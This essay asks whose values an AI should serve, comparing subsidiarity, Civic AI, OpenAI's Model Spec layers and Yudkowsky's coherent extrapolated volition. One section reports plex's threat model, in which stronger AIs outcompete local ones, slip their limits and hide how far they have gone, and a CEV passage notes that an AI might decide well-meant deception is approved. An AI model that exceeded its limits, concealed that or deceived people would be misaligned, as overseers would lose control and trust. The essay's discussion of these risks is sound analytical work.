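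Tang also thinks that ethics is much easier at a local scope, and has said that solving moral philosophy is hard only when the solution has to cover everyone. This is partly right, since the villagers can agree on a shroud without a general theory of burial. But some of their hardest questions concern people who disagree with the custom or live downstream, and a smaller scope makes those people easier to overlook. The Institute for Ethics in AI presents Civic AI as an invitation to collaborate and a complement to existing safety methods. Civic AI's principles are still aims, and an engineer would have to work out how to build a system that stays small.

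Joel Leibo and colleagues made a similar argument in 2025, using the image of a patchwork quilt. They doubted that rational people would converge on a single ethics even under ideal conditions, so they wanted AI developers to treat lasting disagreement as normal and design for it. *Positive Alignment*, by researchers from universities and several leading AI companies, likewise calls for "many legitimate centers of oversight" instead of one chokepoint. Communities would customize their AI systems and keep adapting them.

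*Positive Alignment* allows for both systems that do what people ask and systems that people authorize to hold them to their long-term goals. For example, villagers who knew that they tended to avoid discussing the well could ask their AI to keep bringing it up. The paper calls this consented guidance and contrasts it with guidance towards goals that somebody else has defined.

A patchwork of many decision-making centres doesn't by itself determine which one decides when two claim the same graveyard. Subsidiarity at least starts with the more local centre, if one is more local than the other.

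### What engineers, theologians and users made of subsidiarity

For *Bringing Religious Values Into Design* (2026), Conwill, Levis Scheirer and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame interviewed eight theologians who specialize in Catholic social teaching and eight software engineers with no strong religious affiliation. Everyone received a short description of six Catholic principles, including subsidiarity, and of seven designs for social media and five for language models. For each principle, they picked the designs they would use and explained why.

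For subsidiarity in language models, six of the eight theologians and six of the eight engineers chose "power in the parameters", a design that lets people customize a model. One engineer said it would help smaller communities make better use of the tools. The theologians chose other designs more often than the engineers did. Five theologians but only two engineers picked one that reinforces human rights, and four theologians but no engineers picked one for consistency across languages.

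Four theologians and one engineer also raised the top-down side of subsidiarity, arguing that technology companies are responsible for limiting harmful uses. One theologian said he did not see subsidiarity "simply as a value of decentralization".

With eight people in each group, none of these differences in choosing designs for subsidiarity was statistically significant. The designs also came from earlier work on Catholic teaching, so participants were choosing from a list that already suited it. A historian of Catholic teaching, whom the team interviewed by mistake, found suitable designs for almost none of the principles. The pattern is still plausible, because an engineer with a one-page handout quickly grasps local control but takes longer to learn the higher level's duties. A company that left subsidiarity to its engineers might therefore build many settings for local control but neglect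 the help that the higher level owes.

Conwill, Levis Scheirer and Scheirer (2026), in *Do We Need Subsidiarity in Software?*, examined control over personal data at three levels: the user, the community (such as a school, an employer or a hobby forum) and the platform. They monitored the data that operating systems, browsers, email, search engines, social media and chat programs transmitted in use and while idle. Then they interviewed ordinary computer users about what level of control each kind of software needed.

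People mostly wanted to control their own data, though they were more willing to let the platform control it for browsers, search engines and social media. Chat programs such as Slack and Discord did worst at meeting users' preferences, because users wanted the most privacy there and the programs shared data anyway. In interviews, people also wanted more control at the community level.

The study treats a level of control as necessary if users think it is. This is closer to a test of consent than to either test in the EU treaties, since a platform might need some data for reasons users don't know about, such as catching fraud. But the finding on chat programs shows that a community's control can be partial. Discord helped test gpt-oss-safeguard. On such a platform, a community could write a code of conduct for a model to enforce while the company still decided what happened to members' data.

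### The layers of OpenAI's Model Spec

Most people use AI through a company's service, where the company's rules come first. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Developers, the customers who build applications, direct those applications within the boundaries. Users direct the model's work within the limits that OpenAI and the developers have set.

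In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found this chain of command essentially unchanged. Only the Model Spec can contain "root-level" rules, which nobody lower in the chain can override. Users can explicitly override "user-level" principles, and "guidelines" are weaker defaults that can be overridden even without an explicit instruction.

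The layers in this system don't correspond to communities, though it looks like subsidiarity because a few matters stay at the top and the rest can vary. If the village council built the burial-ground application, it would count as a developer and have a developer's powers, whether or not it represented anyone. If the villagers used an ordinary chatbot instead, each would be a separate user and the village would have no place in the chain.

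The top layer also governs situations that the village's instructions don't cover. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to exercise good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. That is sensible, since no council can foresee every question from a grieving family. But the model learned its judgment from OpenAI, so it follows the company's idea of good behaviour in those situations. Of the arrangements that Follesdal compares, this is closest to a constitution that leaves every unmentioned power to the central authority.

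OpenAI also decides which rules belong in which layer. In the October revision, it moved a principle about controlling and communicating the side effects of a model's actions from the root level to the user level. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though it may make little practical difference given what users could already do. The move is odd under subsidiarity, because effects on outsiders are the usual reason to move a decision up. OpenAI also dropped its separate sections on loving humanity and being curious. It regarded them as style guidance, but Mowshowitz disagreed.

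### A right or a permission

Under Patrick Brennan's distinction, a village that customizes a model on OpenAI's service has only devolved power, which the company can take back. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". Helping to shape a rule gives a village less power than deciding it, and a village that disliked the next revision could only complain or leave the service.

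gpt-oss-safeguard gives a community more independence because anyone can download it. Its licence lets people use, modify and share it freely, and OpenAI has no practical way to recall the copies. If the village keeps one on its own computer, its rules will go on working whatever the company does next.

Even so, the village would depend on OpenAI for how the model interprets those rules. The company developed the method by rewarding a model for matching human experts' judgments of what a policy implied. If the village's policy requires "respectful" treatment of the body, the model will interpret that word according to its training, and those experts may not have known funeral customs like the village's. The council can add examples to the policy and read the model's reasoning to see where it went wrong, but retraining the model would take skills and money that few villages have.

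A company can be justified in setting limits that communities cannot change. No village should be able to switch off a rule against helping to make a biological weapon, and the theologians who raised the top-down side of subsidiarity would presumably agree. But OpenAI both sets the limits and judges whether they are needed, which is much like the power that worries Leo XIV in technology companies. The layers would come closer to subsidiarity if the company had to show why developers or communities could not make a decision themselves, and if someone outside the company reviewed its reasons.

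### Stated rules and idealized values

All these systems follow norms that people have stated. If the council's policy puts new graves beside the stream, gpt-oss-safeguard will flag a reply that offers a plot anywhere else, even though the villagers would change the policy if they knew about the well. The model has no step for working out what they would want with better information. A *kami* would adapt, but only to what villagers told it.

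OpenAI's revised Model Spec comes closer to idealized values but deliberately stops short of adopting them. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, a model should consider how a user might respond to relevant facts, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. For example, it can point out that a user might regret sending an angry email. But the choice still belongs to the user, and the model may not act on its own forecast of what they would choose. According to the passage, a model that privately decides what people really want undermines their agency and risks paternalism.

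Under this rule, the AI would tell the council about the well and let the council decide, though the AI might still refuse to help if the danger to health crossed one of OpenAI's firm limits. A local default for idealized values would go further than any of these systems, because it could let the AI act on its estimate of what the villagers would conclude.

### Whether local AIs could survive stronger ones

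Small AIs that each serve one community may not last if others build much stronger AIs that pursue their own ends. An AI safety researcher who goes by plex raised this objection with Tang in a conversation they later published.

plex's argument starts from what it means to be a more capable agent. Such an agent sees further ahead and steers events better, and it can use that ability to reach positions from which it can steer better still. In a world with both human-level and far stronger agents, the strong ones gain ground at every step. Competition makes this worse, because a system that spends resources on looking after people will lose to one that spends less. A rule that every powerful AI must support 100,000 people would only lead each of them to do so as cheaply as possible. Tang compared the result to a token garden, perhaps with plastic plants.

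plex also doubts that a *kami* would stay small. A fairly capable system with some control over its own development tends to become more capable, so its limits are unstable. Companies would have reasons to loosen them as well, since customers often want an AI that simply gets the job done without supervision. No single step need look like a takeover. Millions of people could each hand over a few more decisions because it was convenient, and plex thinks the whole process might take only a few years.

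Tang replied that people should first learn to control the systems they already have, such as the algorithms that recommend posts and videos. They could then use those systems to help communities coordinate, and only after that build *kamis*. If nobody could safely take the next step, communities that had learned to act together would be able to stop. plex agreed that this would be a very good outcome, but called it ambitious.

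Tang and plex disagreed about whether enough developers would hold back. Tang pointed to Freon, a refrigerant that damages the ozone layer. Governments agreed to phase out such chemicals before alternatives were economically viable at scale, and the deadline pushed companies to develop those alternatives. Tang thinks that limited, steerable AI could likewise become both the responsible choice and the more profitable one. plex replied that manufacturers had reasonably good replacements for Freon and gave up little by switching, whereas AI matters far more to companies and states. It is also much easier to hide how far a system has gone beyond its limits than to detect it.

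plex has the better of the argument about Freon. The case shows that a treaty can create a market for safer technology, but not that companies would accept limits on something they expect to decide who wins. Tang's sequence is more persuasive as a way of getting communities ready to agree on such limits than as a prediction that they will. Nobody has tested either view on systems much stronger than people, and plex still expected that safe AI at that level would need a unified theory of alignment, while endorsing Tang's work as among the most useful approaches around.

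Tang and plex largely agreed that communities need some protection against serious harm. Tang accepted that a community that minds its own affairs can lose everything to an aggressive outsider if nobody can punish the aggressor. plex wanted a stable system at the top that would stop very bad things from happening and leave people free to flourish within it. So even in a world of local AIs, some decisions would have to be made at a higher level, and the communities would need a way to keep whoever enforced those decisions from taking over the rest.

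## One extrapolation base for all humankind

The stable top-level system that plex wants resembles coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI act where the idealized wishes of all humankind agree. He meant CEV as the goal for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, if people knew how to set its goals.

Yudkowsky never offered coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a finished design. In his later Arbital article on CEV, he advises against trying it with the first advanced AI, which he says should carry out limited tasks. He suggests that people could agree beforehand on CEV as the next step.

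### What the AI extrapolates

Knowing more would correct Fred's mistake about the diamond, and thinking faster would help people find better ways to get what they want. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks but, after another week's thought, would prefer to use three ropes and a teddy bear.

CEV also takes into account that people want to be better than they are. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and claims that Steve is a danger to others. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve. It also finds that Fred thinks nobody should kill out of hatred, and that he would be horrified by his decision if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of what Fred wants.

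Finally, the AI estimates what people would want if they "had grown up farther together". It has to model them arguing with and influencing one another, because nobody forms values alone. The extrapolation base therefore also determines who influences people's values as they develop. Villagers who spent another fifty years talking mainly to each other might come to think differently about funerals than if they had spent those years talking to the whole world.

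### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky names three things that make an idealized wish a poor guide to action, though he admits the list is improvised. Spread is uncertainty about what the person would want, as when the AI can predict only a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is inner conflict, as when you would refuse a banana if you got one and complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the idealized wish to you as you are now. At a short distance you would readily agree, at a medium distance you would need long education and argument before the wish seemed obvious, and at a long distance you could not understand it at all.

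In the village, the wish to move the graves away from the stream is short-distance, because somebody only has to explain how the graves affect the well. A wish to give up shrouds that villagers would form only after years of studying other religions is medium-distance. Their wishes have a wide spread if they would choose coffins or shrouds depending on which arguments they happened to hear first. Villagers who want their dead nearby but are also afraid of having them there are muddled.

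When spread and muddle are too great, the AI must leave the problem alone and call a programmer, or shut itself down safely, rather than guess.

### How much agreement it takes

People's idealized wishes cohere when many of them strongly agree and there is no strong opposition. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but in his example, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might balance a minor, muddled preference held by 60%. In that case, each person in the minority counts six times as much as each person in the majority.

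The AI needs less agreement to prevent a specific outcome than to bring one about. Yudkowsky writes that it should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop them from destroying existing cheesecakes.

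Eight billion people might not agree on much, but Yudkowsky expects some disagreements to disappear once people know the facts and think them through. He also argues that hatreds tend to cancel out, because Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, while the wishes of people who loved everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, reinforce each other.

By contrast, a commenter in the online discussion *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* thinks agreement is likely to get harder the further the AI extrapolates, because people's ideas of who they would like to be differ more than their everyday wishes do. The commenter would rather first find out what humanity agrees on and then extrapolate from that. Both convergence and divergence seem plausible. The village and the regional health office would probably come to agree about the well, since that is a question of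 fact, but they might disagree even more about what respect for the dead requires.

### Why everyone alive

The first reason for a universal base is fairness. Yudkowsky writes that the programmers are "ordinary shmucks" and have no claim to a bigger vote than anybody else. He imagines a man named Dennis who thinks he should own the world. Yudkowsky would take advice on whose wishes to include, but he would delete the adviser's own name before reading it. That would leave nothing useful in Dennis's advice, and any advice that remained would have to be a general rule.

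Yudkowsky also distrusts any single group's values, including his own. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers building a superintelligence who are honestly afraid of getting it wrong. They ask themselves what advice they would give an atheist American Jew doing the same job. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be pointless, but they could tell him not to trust his present self, to extrapolate, and to include the whole world, since he would never agree to include only Muslims. They realize that they should take this advice themselves, and Yudkowsky concludes that he should too.

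The third reason is to avoid a fight over whose values the AI will use. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a member of the Taliban and a member of the Swedish Humanist Association. Neither would accept the other's ideal society, or a compromise that let girls go to school only until ninth grade. But both could accept CEV, because each believes a better-informed humankind would share their view. Arbital's article compares them to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree on how to measure it.

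This peace depends on nobody knowing the result, which the article partly acknowledges when it says that agreement is easier before the AI has produced an answer. A reader's comment below the article adds that equal weight for everyone would greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved, and these are the people best placed to wreck the agreement.

Bostrom agrees that CEV leaves some motive for conflict, since a group could enlarge its share of the future by keeping others out of the base. Its members might say that those who fund the AI deserve to own the outcome. He replies that the project exposes everyone to a vast risk and owes them so much compensation that only a stake in the result would be enough. The group might also say that much of humanity has evil preferences, but he suspects that the people quickest to exclude others may be the worst.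 The argument from risk gives the villagers a strong claim to be in the base, but not to have a base of their own.

Yudkowsky considers an even smaller base, in which the AI grants each individual's own idealized wishes. He rejects it as a starting point because a collective process could later decide to leave everything to individuals, but separate individuals could not later rewrite the rules for how they interact, so the programmers would have to get those rules right the first time. The same argument would apply to separate villages, unless the design let them revise the rules together, as states revise treaties.

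### Who counts as everyone

Including all humankind still requires deciding who counts. Bostrom asks whether to include embryos, people with severe dementia, future generations, animals and digital minds. One option he describes is to start with all adults alive when work on the AI begins and let their idealized wishes decide whether to widen the base. Arbital's article also includes small children and tribes that have never heard of AI, who have no power to object but will live in the future the AI shapes.

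Those outside the extrapolation base matter only as far as those inside care about them. Adrià Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, asks how we would feel about a base that included only men, or only the chief executive of the company that built the AI. Idealized men might care about women as much as about themselves, but few women would want to rely on that. Moret argues that animals are in the same position under CEV, and that factory farming gives them less reason to trust that those inside the base would care about them.

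According to Arbital, a strongly committed minority could protect animals, because most people would gain little from hurting them. Bostrom is less sure, because people who don't care about animals might block their protection if the AI acts only on broad agreement. Moret's comparison also illustrates a risk of small extrapolation bases, since the households downstream would have to rely on the goodwill of the idealized villagers.

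Moret, drawing on work by Seth Baum, adds that designers cannot let the AI decide whose views to include, how to identify them and how to combine them. Yudkowsky accepts at least part of this, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

### Leaving local matters alone

Bostrom argues, using food as an example, that CEV need not blend the world's customs into something nobody likes. Cultures have different favourite dishes, but they can all agree that food should not be poisonous. The AI could therefore prevent poisoning and leave people to decide what to cook.

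This is the best argument that a universal base needs no rule of subsidiarity. The AI would protect the well and leave coffins and shrouds alone, and nobody would have to define a village or decide which level should handle burials.

But subsidiarity requires the region to show that it needs to step in, while CEV requires only that idealized humankind wants the AI to act. If the villagers had already found the problem with the well and were about to move the graves, agreement on clean water would not by itself give the AI a reason to wait for them.

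Yudkowsky expects humanity to want restraint. He guesses that people would ask for "emergency first aid" and a few background rules that anyone could learn, and would not want the AI to arrange every detail of their lives. However, CEV would not require the AI to follow this forecast.

Two days after writing his rules about agreement, he weakened them in the same essay, deciding that they might not belong in the AI's starting instructions. If changing those instructions took near-unanimity, humankind could be stuck with the programmers' first guesses. He wanted a strong enough agreement to be able to replace the whole system with a constitution, another AI or nothing at all. Idealized humankind could then adopt subsidiarity, or abolish every local exception.

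### A worldwide majority against a local custom

Local communities can be badly wrong, and sometimes outsiders are the ones who notice. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the year 2000. Some would be horrified that federal law had settled whether black people were people, instead of leaving it to a vote of the whites in each state. He uses the example to argue that the past should not have a veto over the future, but it also supports a universal base. Enslaved people had no vote in their own states, and CEV would give their wishes the same weight as their owners'.

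The case is different when a custom harms nobody, such as leaving the dead in the open air, well away from any water. Yudkowsky's original rules require the least agreement for preventing a very specific outcome, such as one village's rite. If much of humankind still objected to the rite after reflection, the AI could forbid it much more easily than it could impose a single form of funeral on the world.

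Weighing wishes by strength would not help the village much either, though it can protect a large minority, such as a world religion. If the village has 800 people and only 1% of humankind mildly objects, 80 million people are on the other side. To balance them, each villager's wish would have to count for 100,000 times as much as an objector's, compared with six times in Yudkowsky's example.

The best reply is that people might not want their disgust to count. CEV lets them decide which of their own desires the AI should extrapolate. Bostrom gives the example of an alcoholic who wants a drink but would rather not have that desire. An idealized city-dweller might decide that her revulsion at other people's funerals is no reason to stop them. I expect many people would decide this about burial, but far fewer would about customs they think harm children or animals.

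Yudkowsky refuses to guarantee the outcome with a bill of rights. He says that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, and that by imposing them he would be taking over the world. *Position* would instead fix a few constraints in advance. It points out that an AI following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealized humankind approved of well-meant deception. A fixed rule of honesty would stop the AI from lying to a grieving family but would not save the family's rite.

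Yudkowsky's safeguard is a possible "Last Judge", a person who sees the predicted outcome and can only approve or stop it. Arbital's article has a more elaborate check, in case 90% of humanity is selfish enough to want artificial people as slaves. The project's contributors get a single yes-or-no vote on the result, based on their idealized wishes. If they reject it, the AI tries again without the parts of people's wishes that would override everyone else's if given the power. If the contributors reject the second result too, the AI shuts down.

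These checks could prevent a catastrophe, but they would do little for the village. It has no vote of its own, and the judge and the contributors would probably not reject a good future for billions of people over one community's funerals.

A bargaining system might do better. Arbital's article mentions Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which people who care intensely about one decision can use most of their influence on it. The villagers could use theirs on burial. But in a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to Bostrom's original version, in which everyone has a chance of becoming dictator if the bargaining fails. If 1% of people wanted to create a hell for the rest, the others might give them almost anything to avoid that risk. So a system that gives small groups bargaining power also needs to limit what they can threaten.

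### When a village wants help

The villagers may want more from the AI than to be left alone. They might ask it to arrange for the dead to be washed according to their custom, a matter on which humankind has no shared view. If the AI acted only on matters where people's wishes cohere, it would have to refuse.

Arbital's article suggests a way to handle disagreement. If two people ask for juice and you can bring only one kind, you look for one that both like, and if there isn't one, you might toss a coin. You can also give hungry people pizza with the toppings they currently like, without waiting for the world to agree on toppings. Idealized humankind might likewise agree that every village should get help with its own funerals, even though it disagrees about how funerals should be held.

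That answers much of the objection, but the general agreement would need exceptions for harmful customs, and people would disagree about which customs are harmful. If a village unanimously wanted the AI's help with assisted dying and the rest of humankind remained deeply divided, the AI might still do nothing.

Doing nothing also favours whoever is stronger. Suppose a landowner wants to build on the graveyard, and idealized humankind is split over whether owners' rights outweigh the claims of people whose ancestors are buried there. If the AI therefore stays out of it, the landowner, who has the bulldozers, can build.

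## A local extrapolation base by default

In the landowner's case, an AI with a worldwide base does not intervene because idealized humankind is split. Under a local default, the AI would start with the village and could act, because the idealized villagers would very probably agree about their own ancestors' graves. It would turn to a larger community only if someone showed that it had to.

### The rule as a procedure

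The following five steps illustrate one way to apply the EU test in Article 5(3) to choosing an extrapolation base. They are not a published algorithm.

1. Name the decision and its aim.
2. Find the smallest community that contains the people whom the decision mainly affects.
3. Extrapolate that community's values on this decision.
4. Apply the sufficiency test by asking whether acting on those values would achieve the aim well enough.
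5. If it would, stop there. If it wouldn't, move up one level and repeat steps 3 and 4.

If every level fails, the AI uses the one that comes closest to achieving the aim, or the smaller one in a tie. The comparative test matters only in this case, because any level that passes has done better than the failed levels below it.

Step 2, which borrows from the all-affected principle, settles the clearest cases, so a decision about fishing in the open ocean never starts with the village. But many decisions that affect outsiders look local at first. Pumping more water from the river in August can affect households downstream, even if the farmer who wants to do it seems to need only the village's permission.

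*Subsidiarity, States, and Intermediate Groups* offers the closest published scheme, though it is about churches, unions and similar bodies, not AI. Da Silva first asks whether a group has a valid claim to authority, then how far that claim reaches, and then whether the group can serve the purpose that justifies its authority. If it can, the presumption is that others should leave it alone. If it can't, a better-placed group may step in. An outside consideration may defeat the presumption even when the group is serving its purpose, but whoever raises it has the burden of proof.

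A local default needs a similar last step, because an AI could achieve a village's aim perfectly and still do something terrible to one villager. A floor of basic rights that no idealized wish could override would guard against the worst cases, much as the floor in *Position* rules out deception.

### Four decisions at three levels

Some invented scores from 0 to 1 show how the procedure works. Each estimates how fully the AI would achieve the aim by acting on that community's idealized values. A level passes at 0.75 or higher. All four decisions reach the AI as village matters: how to bury people, what the school teaches, how much water farmers may take from the river, and whether a laboratory that engineers viruses may rent the old dairy.

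| Decision | Village | Region | World | Two-part test | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burial customs | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Village | Village |
| School curriculum | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.60 | Village | Region |
| River use | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Region | Region |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 | World | World |

The village passes the test on burial, so that decision stays there. The region scores lower on burial because its villages have different customs and agree on less, and humankind agrees on less still. The village also passes on the curriculum, so the AI never checks the region, though the region would score higher on that question.

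In the river case, the village fails as a base because it leaves out the households downstream. The region passes, as the economic theory of spillovers would suggest, because it includes nearly everyone who bears the costs or enjoys the benefits. In the laboratory case, both fail. An AI acting for either could turn the laboratory away, but the laboratory could still open across the border, and an escaped virus would reach people outside both bases.

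Idealization changes what such scores measure. In the EU, a higher level of government may score better because it has more specialists or better equipment. Idealized villagers already know whatever a laboratory could tell them about their well, so ignorance no longer counts against the village. The village now scores lower mainly because its extrapolation base leaves out people the decision affects, or because an AI acting for the village has no authority elsewhere. If idealization works, a local default should therefore keep more decisions in the village than the EU test would.

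If the AI picked the highest score, the curriculum would move to the region for a gain of 0.08. *Principle of subsidiarity*, a summary on the EU's legal website EUR-Lex, comes close to this rule. It states that the EU does not act unless its action is "more effective" than national, regional or local action, but it leaves out the sufficiency test. Engineers who worked from that summary instead of the treaty would take the curriculum away from the village. If the top level scored highest on everything, they would also give it every decision. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) examines that situation.

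A pass mark of 0.85 would have the same effect on the school, because the village's 0.80 would no longer be enough and the region would pass with 0.88. The other three decisions would stay where they were, though the region would only just keep the river. Whoever sets the pass mark can therefore weaken the presumption without rewording the rule. Da Silva attributes the growth of central power in Canada and the EU partly to low standards for showing that centralization is necessary and efficient. He doubts that a presumption exists at all if it keeps being overridden.

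Real scores would also be uncertain. Suppose the village's score for its school is estimated at 0.80 but could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.90. The village can't prove that it reaches 0.75, and the region can't prove that it falls short, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. If the village has it, the school goes to the region. A local default puts the burden on whoever wants to move the decision, so the school stays with the village.

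The wording of the aim can matter even more than the pass mark. In the example, the aim is to give children a good education. If the region changes the aim to a uniform curriculum, the village's score might fall from 0.80 to 0.10, because the village can change only its own school. The decision then moves up, even though the teaching is as good as before. These numbers illustrate Davies's objection to the EU test. The villagers could also tilt the test in their favor by defining the aim as a curriculum of the village's own choosing, which no other level could supply.

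One remedy would be to let the village state the aim for its own members and let a larger community add only aims that concern people outside the village. The region could then insist on clean water downstream. It could ask for a uniform curriculum only if it could show that differences in curriculum harm outsiders, such as children who move to the village halfway through school. This narrows the loophole but doesn't close it, since almost any local choice affects somebody elsewhere.

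The AI should also repeat the procedure when circumstances change. Jacob Levy, a political theorist whom Da Silva quotes, argues that subsidiarity requires continuing judgments about what each level could do, and he finds no existing federal system flexible enough for this. Constitutions change slowly, but an AI could rescore every decision each year. If the village built a reservoir and its score for river use rose from 0.40 to 0.80, the village would get that decision back. But people can't easily live under rules set by a different level every year, so decisions should probably move between levels less often than the scores change.

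### Three designs compared

Two alternatives to a local default start from all humankind. In one, the AI acts only where humankind's idealized wishes cohere. In the other, it asks idealized humankind which decisions to leave to smaller communities, then serves those communities on whatever terms humankind has set.

| Case | Worldwide base that abstains | Worldwide base that may devolve | Local default |
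|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory wants to engineer dangerous viruses | Prevents it | Prevents it | Prevents it |
| Farms upstream and downstream want the same water | Keeps the water safe but doesn't divide it | Follows the region, if humankind has left rivers to regions | Follows the region |
| The village wants help with a rite that outsiders don't mind | Gives none | Helps, if humankind has left funerals to villages | Helps |
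| Most of humankind objects to a harmless rite | May stop it | Stops it or helps, depending on the terms | Helps |

The school is a less obvious case. An AI that abstains leaves the curriculum to whoever controls it now, such as a ministry in the capital. A worldwide base that may devolve decisions could give the curriculum to the ministry, the village or the parents. The local default gives it to the village as long as the village passes.

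Idealized humankind might choose to devolve decisions along the same lines as the local default, and the two designs would then agree on every case. The village would still be in a different position, because under Patrick Brennan's distinction it would have authority over its funerals by permission, and humankind could take that authority back without showing that the village had failed.

Humankind might also have no clear view about how far to devolve a decision. Perhaps 45% of idealized people would leave schools to villages, 40% would leave them to regions, and the rest would be undecided. A design based on humankind's views needs a rule for such cases, and the local default could be that rule.

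Asking humankind first leaves less to the designers, which is the strongest point in its favour. If they build in a local default, they choose it for everybody, and they may have drawn the levels badly or set the wrong pass mark. Those mistakes would be permanent if nobody could amend the rules later, and for that reason Yudkowsky would not start from individual wishes.

The two approaches can be combined if idealized humankind may amend the procedure but may not rule on a single village's funerals. A majority that disliked open-air burial would then have to pass a general rule, for example against any rite that most outsiders find repulsive. Such a rule would also apply to many of the majority's own customs, which should make people more careful about adopting it.

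### If idealized values converge

The choice of base matters less if idealized values converge. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines how likely this is and, more broadly, whether people will come to agree on what makes the future good.

There are some reasons to expect agreement. People with very different outlooks already value health, wealth and autonomy. Some disputes that look moral are about facts, as when two people differ over legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Advanced AI could clear up many of these disputes. It might also let each person run billions of simulations of what they would think after millions of years of reflection.

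Forethought still expects people to diverge. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them without agreeing on what they are for. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they prefer would both build a hospital. If they had much more power to shape lives, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left, and the second might think this worse than ordinary life.

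People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Two walkers who set out from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, whichever way each goes, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction puts them far apart.

This comparison assumes that no common destination draws the walkers together, but there might be one if reflection can discover moral truths. Forethought accepts that people would then be more likely to agree in their beliefs, but doubts that they would act on a truth that struck them as alien. If there are no such truths, people have to choose how much weight to give their first intuitions, which arguments to accept, and how far they are willing to move from their present views. Two villages could make these choices differently and end up far apart without either making a mistake.

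Forethought sets a demanding standard by asking whether people would agree closely enough to aim for the same nearly ideal future. Most village decisions need much rougher agreement. For example, idealized people could disagree about the best use of a galaxy and still agree that graves should be kept away from the well.

Uncertainty about whether people's idealized values converge is a reason to start locally. If they do, the AI will get much the same answer from 800 villagers as from eight billion people, so starting locally loses little. If they don't, the village may lose its customs if the AI starts from humankind.

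But a small base is harder to predict. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might forecast some wishes of a planet's population much more reliably than those of one person. A village of 800 would still be predictable if its members made up their minds independently. If each had an 80% chance of favouring shrouds, the share in favour would very probably fall within three percentage points of 80%. But villagers influence one another, and one eloquent person could sway most of the others.

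The idealized villagers' values might also diverge. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* objects that CEV treats humanity's moral disagreements as misunderstandings, or as the result of too little time to think. A local default doesn't have to assume this about humankind, but it assumes something similar about the village if it relies on reflection to make the villagers agree.

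In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Joel Leibo and colleagues question whether people's idealized values are any truer than the messy preferences they have now. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Carlsmith argues that people cannot forever aim to approximate an idealized self and have to create themselves, often in the here and now. Both objections apply to a village as much as to humankind, and they favour short extrapolations that villagers would readily accept once somebody explained them.

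### Prejudice in a small community

A village base could preserve the village's prejudices, such as a rule against women speaking at funerals. Idealization would remove the rule if it rested on a false belief, or if the villagers already wished they were fairer, but it might not if they sincerely valued the rule. An AI that modelled them growing up together, with only one another for company, might even predict that they would become more attached to it.

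The AI could reduce this danger by letting the idealized villagers hear outsiders' arguments while still counting only the villagers' wishes. Knowing more includes knowing what women elsewhere think of such rules, and what the daughters who left the village would have said if they had stayed. But some communities would refuse to listen. Forethought expects that some people will accept only reflection that preserves their favourite beliefs, much as politicians choose advisers who broadly agree with them.

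The sufficiency test offers another remedy if the aim covers every member of the village. The region could argue that the village had failed because a funeral at which the widow may not speak is not good enough for her. It would have to show that she minded, or would mind if she had grown up with other possibilities.

Communities sometimes change under outside pressure, without much reflection. Forethought gives the example of polygamy, which was a defining feature of the Mormon Church until the US government pressed the Church to end it. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. An AI extrapolating the community's values in 1880 might have kept polygamy, but one doing so today probably would not. Any extrapolation base includes values shaped by past power struggles, some of which the wrong side won. The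 same is true of humankind as a whole, which has no outsiders to point out its prejudices.

### Dissenters and overlapping communities

Some villagers will disagree with the rest even after idealization. If 780 want shrouds and 20 want cremation, the AI can apply the procedure again at a lower level and let each family decide. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) suggests something similar for video game characters that represent real communities. Designers can divide the communities as finely as they like, so that subgroups can diverge. The paper adds that communities need real power, such as the ability to withdraw, and that those that advocate violence against others should arguably get no platform.

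Splitting works for funerals, because two families can bury their dead differently in the same graveyard, but it works badly for a school with one teacher. The village's extrapolation includes the wishes of dissenting parents, and the floor of rights protects them, but they may still not get the schooling they want.

A local default handles people who belong to several communities fairly well, because it sets the base separately for each decision. Da Silva cites the legal scholar Maria Cahill, whose account of subsidiarity could give even a boxing club its own sphere.

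The procedure fails when two communities claim the same decision and neither contains the other. An old man may live in a village that buries its dead in shrouds and belong to a congregation, spread across ten villages, that uses coffins. No single community is "one level up" from both. For his own funeral, the AI could follow his idealized wishes, since the decision mainly affects him and his family. In a dispute over who controls the chapel, it could use the village and the congregation together as its extrapolation base.

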